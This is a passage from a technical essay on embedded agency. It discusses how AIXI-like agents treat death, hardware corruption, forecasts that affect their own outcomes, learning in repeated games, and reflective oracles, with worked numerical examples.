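Death is the clearest example. Yudkowsky imagined that AIXI, running on a physical computer, might drop an anvil on that computer to see what would happen. AIXI has hypotheses about what it will perceive after the anvil falls, but, according to Bensinger, it can't represent the possibility that it will no longer exist.

Bensinger argues that adding programs that stop wouldn't help much. Suppose one program produces the agent's percepts forever, and another produces the same percepts until the anvil falls and then stops. If the second is 30 bits longer, its prior probability is about a billion times smaller. Both programs predict the same percepts until the anvil falls, so nothing the agent experiences before then can change the ratio of their probabilities, and afterwards the agent is no longer there to learn.

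Another commenter suggests putting several copies of a computable version of AIXI in a room, connecting each to the others' data, and dropping an anvil on one. The survivors would see its data turn to garbage. The simplest program that explains all the data might treat every machine alike, and so predict that an anvil would do the same to any of them. This is a good reply to the argument from simplicity, because a program needs extra bits to make an exception for one machine. But Bensinger points out that these agents are too big to be among their own hypotheses, so none of them could fully model the others.

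### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AIXI already has a way to represent death. Like Solomonoff's mixture, its hypotheses can leak probability when a program falls silent. After history $h$ and action $a$, the missing probability under hypothesis $\nu$ is

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e\nu(e\mid ha).$$

Martin and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the agent dies at that step. An agent that receives no percept takes no further actions, because its policy chooses an action only after a percept. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would if the agent instead entered a permanent state with a reward of 0, so the agent doesn't need a special symbol for death.

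This makes the agent's attitude to death depend on the range of its rewards. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.6 at every step while it is alive. Death is worth 0, so an agent that knows its environment avoids it. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the reward for living to −0.4, but death is still worth 0, so the agent now seeks it. If the agent were certain to survive whatever it did, the subtraction would change nothing, because every option would lose the same amount. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this to make an agent destroy itself once it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

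An agent that has to learn about its environment faces a different problem, because surviving can lead it to underestimate its risk of dying. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.01 at every step. The agent gives equal priors to this environment and a safe one, which never kills it but gives the same relative probabilities to all percepts. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the true environment against the safe one by 0.99. After 500 steps these odds are about 0.0066, and the agent puts its risk of dying at the next step at about 0.0065%, when it is really 1%.

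Nothing the agent sees can raise the odds that its environment is risky, because only its own death would be evidence of that. Martin and colleagues prove that even in a risky environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk goes to zero along the history it actually experiences.

This doesn't contradict Solomonoff's bound, which limits only the expected error, because the chance of surviving 500 steps is 0.66%. The agent's confidence isn't unreasonable either. If half of all environments were risky in this way, more than 99% of the agents that survived 500 steps would be in safe ones. The few in risky environments would be badly wrong and could never find out from experience.

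The safe version also limits what the copies in the room can learn from one another. It gives the same predictions as the risky environment for everything the agent will see, including what happens to the other machines, so only the prior favours one over the other before the agent takes any risks. If the risky environment has a program 20 bits shorter, the agent starts out expecting to be mortal, but surviving about 1,380 steps, each with a 1% risk of death, would cancel that advantage.

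The agent may still believe that dangers it avoids could kill it. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". For example, stepping off a cliff might kill the agent while walking along the top is safe. As long as the agent stays on top, it survives equally well in both versions of the environment, so the odds between them don't change.

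### Actions the agent did not choose

Nate Soares, another critic of Cartesian models, described a game in which an agent's own computation can make it lose prizes. The agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or crack the box open and take them all. Cracking it requires a calculation so long that the agent's hardware heats up, and if a thermometer in the box detects too much heat, the box destroys the prizes. Soares argued that AIXI isn't equipped for this game because it doesn't model its own computation as running on hardware.

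In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) thinks this is a poor example. If a program that approximates AIXI controls which calculations its hardware performs, it will learn which ones lead to heat. If it doesn't control them, the test is somewhat unfair to the program, but with experience of similar situations the program can still predict that it will heat up. In this case, a Cartesian agent can learn what it needs from correlations in its percepts.

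Wyeth proposes a harder version, in which overheating makes the agent take actions it didn't intend. In a simpler variant suggested by Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up after a nuclear disaster, and radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its circuits and make it misbehave.

Suppose the robot can earn 0.6 per step outside a radioactive room. Inside, it earns 1 for pressing the right button and 0 for pressing the wrong one, but the radiation makes it press the wrong one half the time, so it earns only 0.5 per step on average. AIXI plans its actions and doesn't predict them, so it calculates that it will go in, press the right button and earn 1. Afterwards its record contains many wrong presses, each followed by a reward of 0, as they would be in the true environment. Because AIXI's hypotheses assign no probabilities to actions, it learns nothing from having pressed the wrong button, and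 it keeps going back with the same plan.

A Cartesian agent normally learns how much reward its policy will bring because its policy produces its actions. In the radioactive room, the robot knows the result of each action perfectly but is permanently wrong about how much reward it will get.

Wyeth's remedy, which he developed with Hutter, is an agent he calls "hardened AIXI". At each step it ignores the recorded actions and recomputes what it would have chosen, using its policy $\pi$ and the percepts it has received:

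$$a_t^*=\pi(a_1^*e_1\dots a_{t-1}^*e_{t-1}).$$

It then learns how percepts depend on these intended actions. If the radiation turns an intended action $a^*$ into action $a$ with probability $f(a\mid a^*)$, the environment looks to the agent like

$$\mu_f(e\mid a^*)=\sum_a f(a\mid a^*)\,\mu(e\mid a),$$

leaving out the earlier history. The corruption is now part of the environment. As long as a program can describe it, AIXI's list includes $\mu_f$ whenever it includes $\mu$. After enough visits, the robot learns that intending to press the right button brings only 0.5 on average, and stays outside.

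The same method could help with the anvil problem. Engineers could interfere with the agent's circuits in small, reversible ways to teach it that physical damage can keep it from getting the results it intends. It could then infer that an anvil might do this permanently. But the method still requires accurate memories of past percepts and a policy that the agent can recompute correctly, so it would fail if radiation changed those memories.

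An agent could also predict its later actions instead of assuming that it will carry out its plan. Wyeth's more recent proposal uses a reflective oracle to do this. Such a robot could learn from its record that it often presses the wrong button in radioactive rooms. But an agent's doubts about its own actions can also keep it from learning. In an example Wyeth credits to a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent wants to swim from one island to another. It could easily swim there, but it could also stop swimming and drown. If arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.6 and drowning 0, it will jump in only if it is at least 60% sure that it will keep swimming. An agent that starts out less confident stays put and never finds out that it would have succeeded.

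Wyeth suspects that this trade-off is unavoidable: an agent that takes its own future behaviour for granted can't foresee its own corruption, while one that doesn't may hesitate to begin a good plan. He tried to prove that enough self-trust makes the second kind of agent nearly optimal, but has since found a mistake in the proof and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### An agent made of bits on the world's tape

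Hardened AIXI still has percepts and a policy that the world can't change. In 2012, Orseau and Mark Ring proposed models of "space-time embedded intelligence" that place the agent inside the universe's computation to varying degrees. In the most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment.

The machine can overwrite those bits like any others, so a designer can choose only their initial values. Whether they later still contain the agent's beliefs, and whether those beliefs change by conditioning, depends on the rest of the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture every problem of being embedded but assumes too little to be a convincing theory of intelligence. This criticism seems right, at least for learning, because no design can guarantee that the agent will learn anything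 if the universe may replace its bits with zeros at the first step. A convergence theorem for such an agent would need assumptions about how often the world damages it and how much of the damage it can repair.

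## When the hypotheses must describe the agent itself

Even an agent that is never damaged may have trouble finding a true hypothesis. If other people can see its forecasts, or guess them from its actions, its beliefs help produce the data it is trying to predict. The true process generating the data then depends on the agent's prior. The agent can't simply add that process to its hypotheses, because doing so changes its forecasts, and the new forecasts may make the added hypothesis false.

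### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a forecaster announces every afternoon the probability $p$ that a bar will be crowded that evening. People hear the forecast before they decide whether to go, so the chance of a crowd is a function of the forecast, $f(p)$. A forecast is self-consistent if $f(p)=p$, meaning it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it.

| How people react | Chance of a crowd, $f(p)$ | Self-consistent forecasts |
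|---|---|---|
| Some stay away if they expect a crowd | $0.8-0.6p$ | 0.5 |
| Nearly everyone wants company | 0.1 if $p$ is below one half, otherwise 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Nearly everyone avoids crowds | 0.9 if $p$ is below one half, otherwise 0.1 | None |

Suppose the forecaster in the town where some people stay away is certain that the chance of a crowd is always 0.8. Announcing 0.8 lowers the real chance to 0.32, so the hypothesis "the chance is always 0.32" is true, but the forecaster's prior omits it. A statistician adds that hypothesis to the prior with a weight of one half. The next forecast is then 0.56, which makes the real chance 0.46, and now neither hypothesis is true. The posterior keeps moving between the two hypotheses and never converges. In the long run the bar is crowded on about 57% of evenings, the frequency at which the evidence favours neither hypothesis, while the average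 forecast is only about 38%.

A hypothesis can stay true in this town only if it allows for its own effect on the forecast. Suppose it has weight $w$ and gives tonight's crowd a probability of $q$, while the rest of the prior gives $r$. The announced forecast is $p=wq+(1-w)r$, and the hypothesis is true tonight if $q=f(p)$. So the forecast must satisfy

$$p=w\,f(p)+(1-w)\,r.$$

With $w=1/2$ and $r=0.8$, the solution is a forecast of about 0.615, and the hypothesis gives 0.431. The weights will be different tomorrow, so the equation will have to be solved again, but it has a solution for all weights as long as $f$ is continuous. A prior that includes this hypothesis has a grain of truth, so Solomonoff's bound limits the total expected squared error to $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or about 0.35, and the forecasts approach 0.5.

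Where people want company, there are two self-consistent forecasts, and the forecaster can't tell from the data which one it should have made. Suppose it gives equal priors to a constant chance of 0.1 and a constant chance of 0.9. The first forecast is 0.5, so the bar is crowded with probability 0.9. If it is crowded, the next forecast is 0.82 and people keep coming. If it isn't, the next forecast is 0.18 and they mostly stay at home. The forecaster ends up near 0.9 with probability 0.9 and near 0.1 with probability 0.1. Two forecasters with the same prior, in towns with the same habits, can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

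Where people avoid crowds, every forecast is wrong by at least 0.4, so each evening adds at least 0.16 to the total squared error. If the true process had a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, Solomonoff's bound would limit the expected total to about 6.9, but the total would exceed that within 44 evenings. The same contradiction arises for any positive weight, so no prior can have a grain of truth here.

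The equation for $p$ shows how a hypothesis can be true only while the forecaster gives it little weight. Suppose the rest of the prior always forecasts 0.8, and a new hypothesis has a weight of 0.2. If it gives tonight's crowd a probability of 0.1, the forecast is 0.66, people stay away, and the hypothesis is true. After one quiet evening its weight has risen to 0.53, and no probability it gives can be right any more. If it gives 0.1 again, the forecast falls to 0.43 and people come. If it gives 0.9, the forecast rises to 0.85 and they stay away.

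A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule in this town may not notice anything odd, because the forecasts approach 0.5 and the bar is crowded on half of all evenings. But on any given evening the actual chance of a crowd is either 0.9 or 0.1, and anyone who knows the town's habits and has heard the forecast can tell which it is.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that an opponent in a game can defeat any forecasting rule by always taking the action the rule rates less likely. Putnam's recipe does the same, but it requires an adversary who can compute the forecasts. People who hear the forecast don't have to compute it, so extra computing power doesn't protect the forecaster.

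### Learning to predict another learner

Players in a game usually keep their forecasts to themselves, but they act on those forecasts, and their opponents see the actions. In matching pennies, for example, Anne and Bob each show heads or tails at the same time. Anne wins a dollar from Bob if the pennies match and loses a dollar to him if they don't. They play forever, and each cares less about later rounds than earlier ones.

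A strategy for the repeated game gives the probability of each action after every possible record of play. Each player has a prior over the other's strategies and chooses a best reply, meaning a strategy with the highest expected payoff given that prior. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose at random with equal chances in every round.

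Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that learning can lead players to an equilibrium. Suppose each player chooses a best reply and has a grain of truth about the other's actual strategy. Then, with probability one under the strategies they use, their forecasts merge with the true probabilities of future play. For any $\varepsilon>0$, play also comes to resemble an equilibrium in which neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. The players may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

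The theorem relies on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Its demanding premise is again the grain of truth. Anne's prior must cover Bob's strategy, which is his best reply to his prior about her, and Bob's prior must likewise cover hers. If Anne adds a strategy to the ones she considers possible, her best reply may change to one that Bob's prior doesn't cover. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as finding a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best replies to priors over that same class.

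Kalai and Lehrer give a small example in which the strategies a player considers possible for its opponent include the player's own best reply. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example uses the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or forever, but switch to permanent defection as soon as anyone defects. If a player's prior covers only these, then after any defection the player expects the other to defect forever, and should do the same. Before that, the only decision is when to stop cooperating. So the best reply is also one of these strategies, whatever weights the prior gives them.

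### Three strategies for matching pennies

Matching pennies is a harder case. In Nachbar's example, each player considers three strategies possible for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin flip in every round. All three have positive prior weight, so Anne would learn to predict Bob if he really used one of them.

But none of the three is a best reply for Anne. If Bob shows heads in the first round, she can rule out "always tails". He is then more likely to show heads again than tails, so she should show heads too. Her best reply depends on what Bob does, and none of the three strategies does. One best reply for Anne is to copy Bob's first penny in every later round, and one for Bob is to show the opposite of Anne's first penny in every later round.

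Suppose both show heads in the first round, and from then on Anne always shows heads and Bob always shows tails. Anne loses every round from the second on. After the second round, she has seen both heads and tails from Bob, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails". She is therefore certain that he flips a fair coin, and a thousand tails in a row don't change her mind. Given that belief, all her options have the same expected payoff, so she has no reason to stop showing heads.

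Both players would reach the equilibrium with a suitable prior, but they would have to start there. If Anne is certain that Bob flips a coin, every strategy is a best reply for her, including flipping a coin herself. But if she gives even a tiny weight to "always heads" and "always tails", flipping a coin is no longer a best reply, because she can do slightly better by responding to his first penny.

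Giving the players a continuum of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each believes that the other tosses a coin of unknown bias, forecasts by a version of Laplace's rule, and shows the side that the forecast makes more likely to win. Game theorists call this fictitious play. Suppose also that Anne starts as if Bob had already shown 1.5 heads and 2 tails, and Bob starts as if Anne had shown 2 heads and 1.5 tails. Anne then shows tails 3 times, heads 7 times, tails 11 times, heads 15 times, and so on. Both players' forecasts and the frequency of heads approach one half. An onlooker could soon predict nearly every move, but the players can't, because neither has a hypothesis in which the other's moves follow a pattern.

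Nachbar notes that in some games with more actions or more players, even the frequencies of the actions never settle, and play follows cycles that are obvious to outside observers but not to the players.

### Why more hypotheses do not help

Perhaps the players just need to consider more sophisticated strategies. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalises his earlier theorem and shows that in many games this can't work. Suppose each player has a set of strategies that the other considers possible. The theorem concerns three conditions on these sets:

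1. If both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to forecast the other's next move accurately in nearly all rounds.
2. The sets are diverse. If one player's set contains a strategy, the other's contains simple variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If a set contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains a deterministic one that only picks actions to which the randomising one gives a substantial probability.
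3. For any margin, however small, each player's set contains a strategy that comes within that margin of a best reply, after every record of play the player considers possible.

No priors satisfy all three. To see why, suppose Anne uses a deterministic strategy $s$ from her set. Bob could work out what $s$ will do next and show the opposite side of his penny, a strategy Nachbar calls the "evil twin" of $s$. The twin is hardly more complicated than $s$, so a diverse set for Bob contains it. By the first condition, Anne would learn to predict the twin. She would then foresee losing a dollar in nearly every round, when she could break even on average by flipping a coin. So $s$ is not even close to a best reply.

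Randomising doesn't help Anne. If a randomised strategy is a best reply, she must be indifferent between the actions it mixes, so any deterministic strategy that picks among those actions is also a best reply. One of these deterministic strategies is in her set, and it has an evil twin in Bob's set.

The theorem covers matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, however patient the players are. If they are impatient enough, it covers every game in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as all the others whatever the opponent does. This version does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is such an action.

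Anne's set might consist of all strategies that remember at most ten rounds, or all those that a program can carry out. Such sets are diverse, and if they are countable, some prior makes them learnable, but then the best reply lies outside the set. Nachbar (2005), the published version of the paper, shows that if the sets are rich enough and learnable, neither player anticipates any of the opponent's best replies, as if each were certain of being the more sophisticated player. Philip Dawid made a related observation in 1985, that Bayesian forecasters in general tend to make forecasts more complicated than any process they consider possible.

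This does not affect Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which only describes what happens if players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. It is harder to explain why their beliefs would contain one. Nachbar had hoped to derive it from caution alone, by having players treat a wide range of strategies as possible. His result implies that they must also rule out certain strategies that are no stranger than the ones they allow, which amounts to being partly in equilibrium before the first round.

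Norman (2022) replies that the first condition is too strong. For play to approach an equilibrium, the players only have to learn to predict each other's optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. An evil twin is then no obstacle if no sensible opponent would use it. Norman finds that, under this weaker requirement, learning and optimising are compatible in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This seems a fair criticism, since a player has little reason to worry about failing to predict strategies that nobody will use. In matching pennies, though, the evil twin of Anne's strategy is what an opponent who had understood her would play. Another response is to drop the deterministic counterparts in the second condition, as Wyeth and colleagues do using an oracle that randomises.

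### Opponents with slightly unknown payoffs

Nachbar's theorem restricts what the players believe. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) allows any beliefs and instead makes the players slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. In its example, two people play matching pennies for ice cream cones, milk shakes, cokes and bags of chips, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize.

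Suppose first that the players, Anne and Bob, care only about the current round. Anne's payoff is 1.03 if both show heads, 0.98 if both show tails and −1 if they don't match. If she forecasts that Bob will show heads with probability $p$, her expected payoff is $2.03p-1$ from showing heads and $0.98-1.98p$ from showing tails. These are equal only if $p = 198/401$. At any other forecast, one action has a higher expected payoff, and she chooses it with certainty.

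After a given number of rounds, only finitely many records are possible, so Anne can have only finitely many forecasts. If her payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range before the game, the probability that any of those forecasts makes her exactly indifferent is zero. The same is true of Bob, so neither ever randomises.

So at least one player forecasts badly in every round. The loser chose the losing action because they thought the opponent was more likely to show the other side of the penny. They therefore gave a probability of at most about one half to an action the opponent was certain to take. As in the town where people avoid crowds, the forecasts can't all be correct, but here either player may be the one who is wrong.

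Patient players could use more elaborate plans, in which their current moves affect the opponent's later ones. To deal with these plans, Foster and Young suppose that both players forecast well for a long stretch and derive a contradiction. The game is nearly zero-sum, so if the forecasts are good, one player can expect to win only about as much as the other expects to lose. Each can roughly break even by flipping a coin in every round, so neither can expect to do much better. But if either player's next move were predictable, the other could win that round and flip coins afterwards, and so expect to do noticeably better than break even. Both must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch. A player randomises only if two quite different long plans have exactly the same value, and such ties have probability zero when payoffs are drawn from a continuous range.

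The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, after small independent random amounts are added to the payoffs. It assumes that the players optimise perfectly and learn only from the actions they see. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, and with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. Learning to predict requires only that the average squared error of a player's next-round forecasts goes to zero, so this is a failure even by the most lenient standard, almost weak merging.

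This holds for any prior, even the best possible one. Suppose Anne knows the distribution of Bob's payoffs and how he would play with each of them. If half of the possible Bobs who fit the record would now show heads and half would show tails, her forecast for heads is 0.5, which is the correct average over those Bobs. But the actual Bob knows which he will show, so her forecast differs from his strategy by 0.5. Anne's forecasts are as good as they can be by her own probabilities, but they need not approach the actual Bob's strategy because he is one of a continuum of possible Bobs, each with prior probability zero.

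The result matters less if players optimise only approximately. The argument fails for a player who randomises whenever two actions are nearly equally good, because that player doesn't need an exact tie. Nachbar's second theorem is more robust because it also covers players who settle for nearly best replies.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

A single agent can run into the same difficulty if its hypotheses cover its own behaviour. AIXI avoids this by assigning no probabilities to its actions, so it can't learn that it often presses the wrong button in a radioactive room. The obvious remedy is to treat the whole record of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, as one sequence and predict it with Solomonoff's mixture $M$. To evaluate an action, the agent appends it to the record so far and uses $M$ to predict the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter call an agent that plans with these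 predictions "joint AIXI".

AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. This protects it as a Cartesian agent, whose hypotheses describe only the environment. It becomes a handicap when the hypotheses must also describe the agent's actions, because the true process then includes AIXI's own policy, which none of the hypotheses can match. The same kind of problem arises when two copies of AIXI play matching pennies, because each copy's environment contains the other, and its hypotheses don't include such an environment.

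Modelling its own actions also changes how the agent learns, because its hypotheses gain or lose weight according to how well they predict its actions as well as its percepts. Suppose one hypothesis is that the agent pulls the right lever with probability 0.9 and the lever pays, and another is that it pulls the lever with probability 0.1 and the lever doesn't pay. With equal priors, a Cartesian agent would give the lever a 50% chance of paying. Joint AIXI, when considering what would happen if it pulled the lever, treats the pull as evidence for the first hypothesis and gives a 90% chance. Wyeth and Hutter connect this with evidential decision theory, which recommends actions according to what they would indicate about the world.

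A hypothesis that predicts the agent's actions well can also keep a high posterior probability while being wrong about the environment. Suppose the environment copies the agent's action, so that action 1 brings percept 1 and action 0 brings percept 0. One hypothesis correctly models the copying but models the actions as fair coin flips, so it gives each round a probability of $0.5\times1=0.5$. Another assigns probability 0.9 to each action the agent takes but only 0.6 to the percept matching it, so it gives each round $0.9\times0.6=0.54$. After 100 rounds, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 2,200 in favour of the second hypothesis, even though it is wrong about the environment.

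One would expect a rich mixture to fix this by including a hypothesis that predicts the actions well and also knows about the copying. Let $\kappa$ be the hypothesis that forecasts actions exactly as $M$ does and always expects a copy. If $M$ dominated $\kappa$ with a constant $c>0$, the factors for the actions would cancel, leaving

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}M(e_t\mid a_1e_1\dots a_t)\ \ge\ c$$

for every $n$. The agent's forecasts of the copied percepts would then approach certainty, whatever actions it took.

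But Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail. A result that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 implies that, on some infinite sequence of actions, the forecast of the copied percept falls short of certainty by a fixed margin infinitely often. The product above then goes to zero, so $M$ cannot dominate $\kappa$. A likely reason is that $\kappa$ uses $M$'s forecasts, which no program can approximate from below, so $\kappa$ may not be among the hypotheses in $M$. The Cartesian mixture keeps a positive constant because it gives the copying environment positive weight and doesn't have to predict the actions.

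The forecasts go wrong infinitely often, but they may still be right at most steps. The failure also occurs only if no program can produce the sequence of actions. If a program could produce it, a program could also produce the whole record of actions and copies, and Solomonoff's bound would guarantee that the forecasts converge. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions because they have no useful guarantee about the ones the agent would choose.

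A small change recovers part of the result. The probabilities that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one, so Wyeth and Hutter rescale them to add up to one. The probability of the actual percept then approaches one in every deterministic environment on the list that never stops producing percepts, including the copying environment. This holds even if an adversary chooses the actions. The theorem gives no rate of learning, whereas a Cartesian agent's total error has a finite bound. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

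They also describe a different mixture, which extracts each joint hypothesis's forecasts of percepts and weights the hypothesis only by how well those forecasts have done. This mixture dominates the Cartesian one, so an agent that used it would learn the copying rule whatever actions it took. But the agent's past actions would no longer be evidence for or against any hypothesis about how it behaves, and the reason for modelling actions was to use that evidence.

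Nobody has shown that joint AIXI's own policy would ever choose the actions that mislead it, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it could. Suppose the percept in the copying environment is also the reward, so that action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 always earns 0. If the agent ever settles on action 1, a program could generate its whole record, so its forecasts of the copies will become accurate. If it keeps switching between the two actions in a way no program could reproduce, the known theorems don't establish whether it will learn that its percepts copy its actions.

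## Reflective oracles and priors that include their own user

An agent that appears in its own hypotheses needs a prior that still contains the truth after the agent adopts it. For years the only known examples were small, such as the list of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until some fixed round and then defect. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that even this list fails if one adds tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because the best reply is then no longer on the list. Since 2015, papers have constructed priors that cover every computable process and the agents who use those priors. Most of these constructions rely on an idealised device called a reflective oracle.

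### A program that asks about itself

One program can often predict another by running it. This fails when two programs try to predict each other, because each runs the other, which runs the first, and neither finishes. An oracle that determines whether any ordinary program halts doesn't help, because it doesn't cover programs that use the oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that can. A question consists of a program $M$ and a fraction $p$, and it asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$. The program may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. If $O(M,p)$ is the probability that the oracle answers yes, the oracle is reflective when

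$$P(M=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=1,\qquad P(M=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=0.$$

If the two numbers are equal, the oracle may answer yes with any probability, and each call gets a fresh random answer.

Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $1-r$ were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes, and the program would never output 1. If $1-r$ were below one half, the oracle would always have to answer no, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $1-r=1/2$, and the oracle must answer yes with probability one half. If the program asked about 0.7 instead, it would output 1 with probability 0.7 by the same reasoning.

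The oracle also provides a correct forecast for the town where nearly everyone avoids crowds. No forecast was self-consistent there, because the chance of a crowd jumped from 0.9 to 0.1 when the forecast reached one half. Suppose people instead ask the oracle each evening whether the chance of a crowd is above one half, and all get the same answer. If the answer is yes with probability $r$, the chance of a crowd is $0.9-0.8r$. When $r=1/2$, this chance is exactly one half, so the oracle's rule allows it to answer at random.

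This solution changes the town more than it changes the forecaster. People who could read the exact forecast and always stayed at home when it was one half would still make every forecast wrong. A program that relies on the oracle can't follow such a rule reliably, because the oracle may give either answer when the forecast is exactly one half.

### Why consistent answers exist

Suppose a program asks only one question, about itself, and asks it a limited number of times. If the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, the probability $g(r)$ that the program outputs 1 varies continuously with $r$. The oracle can always answer no if $g(0)\le p$, and always answer yes if $g(1)\ge p$. Otherwise $g(0)>p>g(1)$, so $g(r)=p$ for some $r$ between 0 and 1, and the oracle can answer yes with that probability.

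When many programs query the oracle about one another, all the probabilities must be consistent with one another. For a finite list of questions and a limited number of calls, Fallenstein and colleagues turn the problem into a game in which one player for each question chooses yes or no. Choosing yes gives the player a utility equal to the probability that the program outputs 1, and choosing no gives a utility of $p$. The player's best response therefore follows the oracle's rule, including the freedom to randomise when the two are equal. Extra players supply independent answers to repeated calls. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and each equilibrium of this game gives a consistent set of answers. A more abstract fixed-point theorem shows that consistent answers exist for all questions together.

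There may be several consistent sets of oracle answers. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. That probability could consistently be 0, one half, or 1, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which.

### From single games to learning

The agents in the 2015 paper have nothing to learn, because they know the game and one another's programs. Each consults the oracle to find its best action. In matching pennies, Anne asks whether Bob's program shows heads with probability above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes. Bob asks the same about Anne and shows tails if the answer is yes. If Anne were more likely to show heads, Bob would always show tails, but then Anne would always show tails too, which is a contradiction. The only consistent outcome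 is that both show heads with probability one half. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium results from some reflective oracle.

Also in 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor applied the oracle to Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Their reflective AIXI mixes over all environments that a program with the oracle can generate, so unlike ordinary AIXI, it has hypotheses that contain other agents of its own kind. They stated without proof that a program with the oracle could carry out the optimal policy, and the 2016 paper proved it.

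The construction works because the mixture is one of its own hypotheses. A program can find the mixture's forecast to any accuracy by asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. If a program may never halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible symbols, which makes every program a proper hypothesis.

Putnam's recipe no longer produces a process outside the mixture. Suppose an adversary queries the oracle on whether the mixture's forecast of a 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The adversary is a program with access to the oracle, so it has positive prior weight, say $2^{-20}$. Whenever the forecast isn't exactly one half, the adversary's next bit is certain and the mixture gives it a probability below one half. Each such step adds more than $\ln 2$ to the total relative entropy,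 whose expected value is at most $20\ln 2$, so the expected number of these steps is less than 20. At all other steps, the adversary outputs random bits that come to resemble fair coin tosses, matching the forecast of one half.

The forecast can be exactly one half so often because the oracle can adjust its randomisation to make it so. Suppose the adversary's hypothesis has a weight of 0.53 and the others forecast a 1 with probability 0.8 on average. If the oracle randomises so that the adversary produces a 1 with probability about 0.23, the overall forecast is one half, which is the value at which the oracle is free to randomise.

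### What "limit-computable" means

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can produce estimates of the oracle's probabilities that converge to the right values, but nobody can tell how close the current estimates are. The same is true of the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture.

Their program searches a tree of partial oracles. At each stage it guesses the answers to a few more questions, rounded to a finer grid, and runs the programs in those questions for a few more steps to check for inconsistencies. If no extension of the current guesses passes, it goes back and revises an earlier guess. A reflective oracle exists, so some path through the tree never fails. Each level has finitely many options, so the program revises each level finitely often and its guesses eventually settle on a consistent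 path.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also prove that no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide whether other programs halt. Such a program could also work out the limit-computable oracle's probability for a question about itself, without asking the question. It could then do the opposite with certainty, so no answer from the oracle could be consistent.

### Which players reach equilibrium

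A grain of truth doesn't make a Bayesian agent explore, so the 2016 paper uses Thompson sampling for unknown games. If every player uses this method, then for any margin $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply approaches one over time. This holds in every computable game, even if the players don't initially know the rules or that other players exist. As before, a player's strategy is compared only with what that player can still achieve.

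Wyeth and colleagues supply the result that Kalai and Lehrer's work needed. Their players simply maximise expected payoff in a known, repeated game where everyone sees all the actions. Each player's prior about an opponent covers every strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out. A best reply to such a prior is also one of these strategies, so every player's prior has a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore applies, and play almost surely comes to resemble an equilibrium to within any chosen margin. The players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

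In matching pennies, impatient players both come to show heads about half the time, although neither has a reason to prefer randomising. When two actions have exactly the same expected payoff, the player's choice depends on the oracle's random answer.

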